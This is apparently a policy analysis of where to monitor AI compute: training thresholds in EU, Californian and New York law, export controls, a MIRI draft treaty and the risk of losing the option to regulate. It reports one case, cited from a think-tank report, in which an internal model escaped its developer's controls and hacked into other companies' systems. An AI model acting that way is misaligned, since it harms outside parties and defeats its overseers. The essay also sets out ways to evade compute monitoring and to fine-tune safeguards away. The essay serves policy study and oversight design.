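A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train needs only a few to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the largest open models' one terabyte of weights, although running a model takes some additional memory. Even one of the strictest proposed treaties would monitor only clusters of 16 or more H100s. A government that waited until after training to start monitoring might have to search for machines small enough to fit in an office.

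Barnett therefore argues for preventing the training of dangerous models. If one already exists, monitors could look for prohibited uses, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Either method would require governments to bring even small clusters into monitored sites.

The number of chips someone needs depends heavily on how much inference they run. Thirteen chips may be enough to run a model, but running thousands of copies to do AI research takes thousands of chips or more. Ord calculates that if better performance requires 100 times as much computation per task, the same data centre can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Barnett thinks that some dangerous uses may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

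A person who wants a few answers about making a weapon does not have this problem, because they can use a lot of inference on each question. Ord suggests, for example, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much inference. Current methods often stop improving before that point. Even so, a rule that covered only large inference clusters would be better at detecting automated research than this kind of misuse.

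Cloud companies already have some of the tools for monitoring inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling a model in use, and finds that 15 have a technical basis in commercial products. But these methods depend on a cooperative provider and on users with limited skill and resources, so they aren't necessarily ready for enforcing a law. Ansari considers none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Someone with the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove its built-in safeguards. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating as Ansari on five.

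Checking customers' identities is also harder for inference than for training. A large training customer typically rents many chips for a long time, while inference customers may send huge numbers of small, automated requests. One person can spread these requests over many accounts, and someone with their own hardware needs no account. Reading the requests would reveal more about their purpose but also expose what ordinary people ask an AI model. Ansari warns that the law on this kind of monitoring is less developed than the technology.

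Monitoring only AI companies' internal inference would affect fewer people. The AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until, for example, nine months after its training ends. The public would probably have access to the model before it could help build its successor. Dean and Larsen think their log could help verify such a delay, since it records which model handled each inference job and links internal use to the research jobs it started. An auditor would still have to decide whether a session was AI research, ordinary programming or a safety test, and might have to read it to find out.

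## Which stage fits which policy purpose

The stage worth monitoring depends on the policy's purpose, and so does the amount of cheating a monitor can tolerate. An auditor who reads a company's internal AI sessions can help verify a slowdown but can't keep chips from a rival. A regulator can learn a lot from companies that mostly tell the truth, but a government enforcing an export ban or a treaty has to assume that some people will lie.

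### What current laws count

Transparency laws mostly deal with companies that intend to obey them. Regulators can therefore rely on the companies' own records, and the main difficulty is deciding which models to cover.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must then assess and reduce risks such as loss of control over the model. The Act's basic duties, which include documenting the model and summarising its training data, apply to general-purpose models and begin at a much lower level. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

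Many European companies modify existing models instead of building their own. A Commission spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that a small modification should not bring all the duties of a developer. A company therefore becomes the new provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure has to use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

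The rule can be stricter for a company that doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. That is only 5% of the original compute, so the company is exempt if it knows the original figure. If it doesn't, it becomes a provider because it exceeds the fallback threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the new provider's basic duties cover only the modification, but the systemic-risk duties apply in full.

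California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law has no one-third rule, so its wording could cover a company that makes a small change to a model already above the threshold. However, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10^26 FLOP.

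A hypothetical model shows how these rules differ. Its developer pretrains it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then post-trains it with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much. That ratio is high, but Cursor's ratio for Composer 2.5 may have been higher. On 30,000 H100s, pretraining takes about eight days at 40% of peak speed, and post-training takes about 154 days at 10% of peak.

| Rule | Compute that counts | Result for the invented model |
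|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | All training | Crosses the threshold about eight days into post-training |
| EU, if a second company does the post-training | The modification, compared with the original training | The second company becomes a provider after about ten days |
| California, 10^26 FLOP | Original training and later modifications | Stays below, at 4.8 × 10^25 |
| An imaginary rule for pretraining only, 10^25 FLOP | Pretraining | Stays below |

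The European threshold covers this model only because post-training counts. If both stages were two and a half times as large, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model would also cross the Californian threshold. It would cross four-fifths of the way through post-training, when the developer's staff might have been using intermediate versions for months. A developer who plans such a large total can report it in advance. With reinforcement learning (RL), though, a developer may keep training for as long as the model improves, and cross a threshold without having planned to.

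Even a complete count of training compute misses some ways around a threshold. *Beyond Training* describes four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute on a finished model. The first three involve some training, which a law could count, but extra inference adds nothing to the training total. None of the European, American or British thresholds that Ansari reviewed covers inference at deployment. He still considers thresholds useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

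Internal use is harder to classify. Ord reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only when a company puts a model on the EU market. Ansari cites legal research by Pistillo concluding that the Act also applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems a company uses internally. Even if Pistillo is right, nobody has worked out in detail what the Act requires for internal inference.

California and New York require companies' published safety frameworks to cover internal models. But neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had escaped its controls and hacked into other companies' systems, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report such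 incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use.

The Institute also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between pretraining, RL, experiments and customers. Dean and Larsen want legal penalties for false figures, but the Institute opposes a legal mandate for this information and would reserve mandates for matters such as risk management and incidents. Voluntary figures may be enough for researchers who want to understand where progress comes from. They would be a weak basis for enforcing a limit, because a company that broke the limit could stop publishing.

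For transparency, a regulator gains more from knowing the total compute used across all kinds of training, along with reports on internal use, than from closely monitoring any one stage. Calculating the total requires no new hardware, and the regulator can ask for more detail when a model crosses the threshold.

### Keeping compute from a rival

A government that wants to slow a rival doesn't need to know which stage of training limits capability, because a shortage of chips affects every stage. Chips can also be stopped at a border, unlike algorithms and data, so export controls target chips and the machines that make them.

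Chipmaking equipment matters because a country that can make its own chips no longer depends on imports. According to the Institute for Progress, controls on this equipment have left China with 1 to 2 percent of American capacity to produce AI computing power. Yet China has about a tenth as much compute available as the United States, because Chinese companies also obtain chips or computing power from abroad.

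Smuggling and approved sales of chips such as the H200 each account for part of the difference. The Institute also criticises the United States for not enforcing its rules on chip foundries such as TSMC and Samsung, which may be producing chips for companies that secretly act for Chinese buyers. Chinese companies can also rent the most advanced chips in other countries. The White House has asserted that Moonshot used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand.

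Detecting these routes requires different records. Customs and sales records can reveal a diverted shipment, but a foundry's customer may be a front company whose paperwork is in order. Rentals may appear only in the cloud provider's accounts, and the American licensing rule of November 2026 covers only some rentals.

The Institute estimates that the tenfold advantage in compute gives American developers a lead of about eight months. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, which the Institute considers possible, a developer with a tenth of the compute could match today's best model in about a year, provided it learns of the better methods. By the same reasoning, a hundredfold advantage would give a two-year lead. The Institute expects tighter controls alone to extend the lead by only several months.

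Chip controls do little to stop a rival from copying a trained model, because neither distillation nor stealing the weights takes much compute. The Institute cites an industry estimate that preventing unauthorised distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. Chip controls would help somewhat against distillation, because a small student model learns less from a large teacher, but the company that runs the teacher is better placed to notice millions of suspicious requests. The Institute would like clearer antitrust rules so that companies can warn one another about such requests.

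Export controls are also unsuited to a mutual limit. They give China no information about what American companies are building, and China has no reason to help an inspector count chips that the United States wants to take away.

### A draft treaty with several layers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, including Barnett, drafted such an arrangement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions.

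Members would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are under their current owners, while some smaller clusters would have to move. Members would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first see the code and training data. Such runs could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

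Scher and colleagues propose a separate, lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A cap only on new pretraining would leave people free to make these models much more capable with RL. Scher and colleagues accept that they can't stop people from using published weights, but think inspectors can prevent large modifications. They count any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so a company could not avoid the lower cap by calling its work continued pretraining.

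The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, but does not specify whether generating rollouts for RL counts. In the earlier example of a model that trains on its own better answers, each round used 6 × 10^21 FLOP for training and 2 × 10^23 for generating rollouts. A round needs no approval if only the training counts, but is about twice the post-training cap if the rollouts count too. The negotiators would also have to decide whether a developer must add up the compute from successive rounds.

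Small clusters outside the monitored sites could do some training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. They would reach the post-training cap in about 73 days and could then exceed it without any inspector present. RL at 10% of the chips' 16-bit peak speed would take about two years to reach the same cap, so unmonitored clusters leave more room for ordinary fine-tuning than for RL.

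Better methods would gradually make these small clusters more useful. After three years of progress at Barnett's lowest rate, threefold a year, 16 H100s could achieve in 27 days what now takes them two years. A government could respond by monitoring ever smaller clusters, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

The draft therefore also restricts research into methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much easier to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier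 development.

| Layer | What it covers that the others miss | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in monitored sites | Clusters that nobody has declared, whatever they run | Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents |
| Caps on training, with checks on how chips are used | Large pretraining and post-training runs on declared chips | Better methods that need less compute |
| Restrictions on research | New methods, including ways to train across many small clusters | Secret research, and research by AI systems |

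The layers also support one another. Inspectors who find an unfamiliar method in an approved run have evidence of forbidden research, even if every researcher they interviewed denied it. Checks on declared chips accomplish little if a member has a large undeclared stock, so the draft combines domestic searches with foreign intelligence.

Technical methods can't yet verify everything the draft requires, so inspectors would initially need continuous access to the chips. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The draft also allows limits on the speed of connections between chips, but these would restrict RL less than pretraining because rollouts need little communication.

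The draft is weakest on inference. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to detect the creation of a new model than to show that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. A year later, the Institute for Progress cited an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, in which models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time. This is only one company's experiment, but it weakens the case for leaving inference alone.

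### How governments could lose the option

A government may not want such an agreement now but may want to be able to make one later. Barnett examines 15 developments that could make one harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each development.

Barnett considers four obstacles reversible: successful cheating on chip monitoring, the political influence of AI companies, refusal to accept international inspections, and a lack of credible enforcement. Six others would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips, the loss of a concentrated chip supply chain, methods for training over many small clusters, and society's growing dependence on AI. People who rely on AI for work or companionship may oppose restrictions, even though his preferred regime would let them keep using existing models.

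The five that he considers almost impossible to reverse are better algorithms, new approaches to AI, and the creation, release or independent spread of dangerous models. A government can search for hidden chips, at great expense, but it can't make researchers forget an efficient training method. It also can't prove that every copy of a model is gone, because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, and a developer who wanted to keep one secretly would have easier access to the hardware than any outside thief.

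These developments can make one another worse. For example, a given stock of untracked chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. A chip register is therefore useful early, before a government knows whether it will need one, but a register can't make up for a method that lets someone train a dangerous model on a few processors.

Barnett thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. The uncertainty is real, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend or how much freedom to restrict, since the same argument would apply in any year. His ratings are also judgements that aren't based on measurements. For now, he proposes fairly modest measures, including checking the location of new chips, offering small customers cloud computing instead of selling them chips, and requiring developers to report their models' capabilities.

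### The case against wide coverage

The treaty's economic cost would be large. Its cap of 10^24 FLOP is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 used to train DeepSeek-R1, so companies could not train another model with that much compute, even using methods from early 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, that industry and financial markets would bear costs, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They accept these losses because they think the alternative could end in human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is much lower, or who expects developers to solve the safety problems as they go, would have little reason to accept them.

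Trade secrets are a problem even in a much milder agreement. War on the Rocks considers one where the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check the declarations. It would not cap training runs, only give each side warning of them. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold for declaration, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could use this information to work out how quickly the other country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work.

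The article argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Sharing more data gives better assurance but exposes more secrets. Withholding data leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks. Inspectors can also keep the records for years, so a country deciding what to share must guess what future AI systems will be able to infer from them.

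This argument is theoretical, and the strength of the effect depends on what the monitor collects. A power meter that takes two readings a second reveals less than the complete code and data for a training run. The draft treaty would show that code and data to inspectors from a rival government for any run above 10^22 FLOP. It would log the inspectors' access and forbid them to take data away, but they could still remember ideas they saw. Covering more stages usually means collecting more of this revealing evidence, because companies try out their ideas in the stages that are hardest to see from outside.

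Restrictions on research also threaten civil liberties. Scher and colleagues compare their proposal with the American rule that certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. They acknowledge that the constitutionality of the nuclear rule is unresolved. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also controlled encryption exports as weapons for much of the Cold War and until 1996, which held back civilian use of encryption. A rule against better AI algorithms would affect far more practitioners than work in nuclear weapons design. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, by the draft's estimate.

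A government could also misuse the powers. It could use a list of researchers and their employers to find critics, and the draft's proposed remote switch for disabling chips to shut down a legitimate business. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement creates some openings for authoritarian abuse, and suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They argue that the greater danger is superintelligence itself, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That comparison holds only if superintelligence is close and those people could control it, but the monitoring powers would exist either way.

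### Preparing without committing to a limit

While these disagreements continue, the Institute for Progress suggests looking for measures that would be useful even if the risks turn out to be small. These measures should concern only activities that could cause serious, irreversible harm, and slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should not put cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that a few companies could capture.

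Several of the Institute's 23 recommendations would improve monitoring directly. The Institute reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical methods for verifying how AI chips are used. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to fund this work, lend researchers hardware, and build one data centre that outsiders can fully verify. A good test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than a frontier company spends on compute.

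The most useful proposal may be a competition in which teams try to cheat and to catch each other cheating. Each team would receive a cluster of less than one megawatt, run real training and inference on it, and agree to mock limits with the other teams. Organisers would pay teams for breaking the limits undetected and for proving that another team had broken them. Much of the evidence on detection comes from simulations or small experiments in which the same researchers designed both the detector and the evasion. A competition would give evaders a reason to try harder, although small clusters might not behave like the largest sites.

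Other recommendations are low-regret mainly for someone who shares the Institute's view of competition with China. The Institute wants tighter export controls, more electricity and easier construction of data centres, partly to extend the American lead and gain leverage in negotiations. A longer lead might instead weaken the reason to negotiate. War on the Rocks points out that a country that expects being first to bring a lasting advantage has little incentive to warn its rival. New data centres would also increase the number of chips that an agreement must cover, although large, new American sites are the easiest to register.

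The Institute and Barnett agree on much of what to do now: track chips, protect the controls on chipmaking equipment, develop verification methods, require more transparency and talk to China. But the Institute would have governments wait to use these preparations until automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, while Barnett would have them act before anyone trains a model that can do such research.

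Waiting for a threshold is the less burdensome policy if testers can recognise it in time. In the Institute's most worrying scenario, automated research produces large jumps in capability every week or even every day. A regulator who needs 60 days to decide would then have to set the threshold well below the level anyone considers dangerous, giving up some of the harmless progress the Institute wants to protect.
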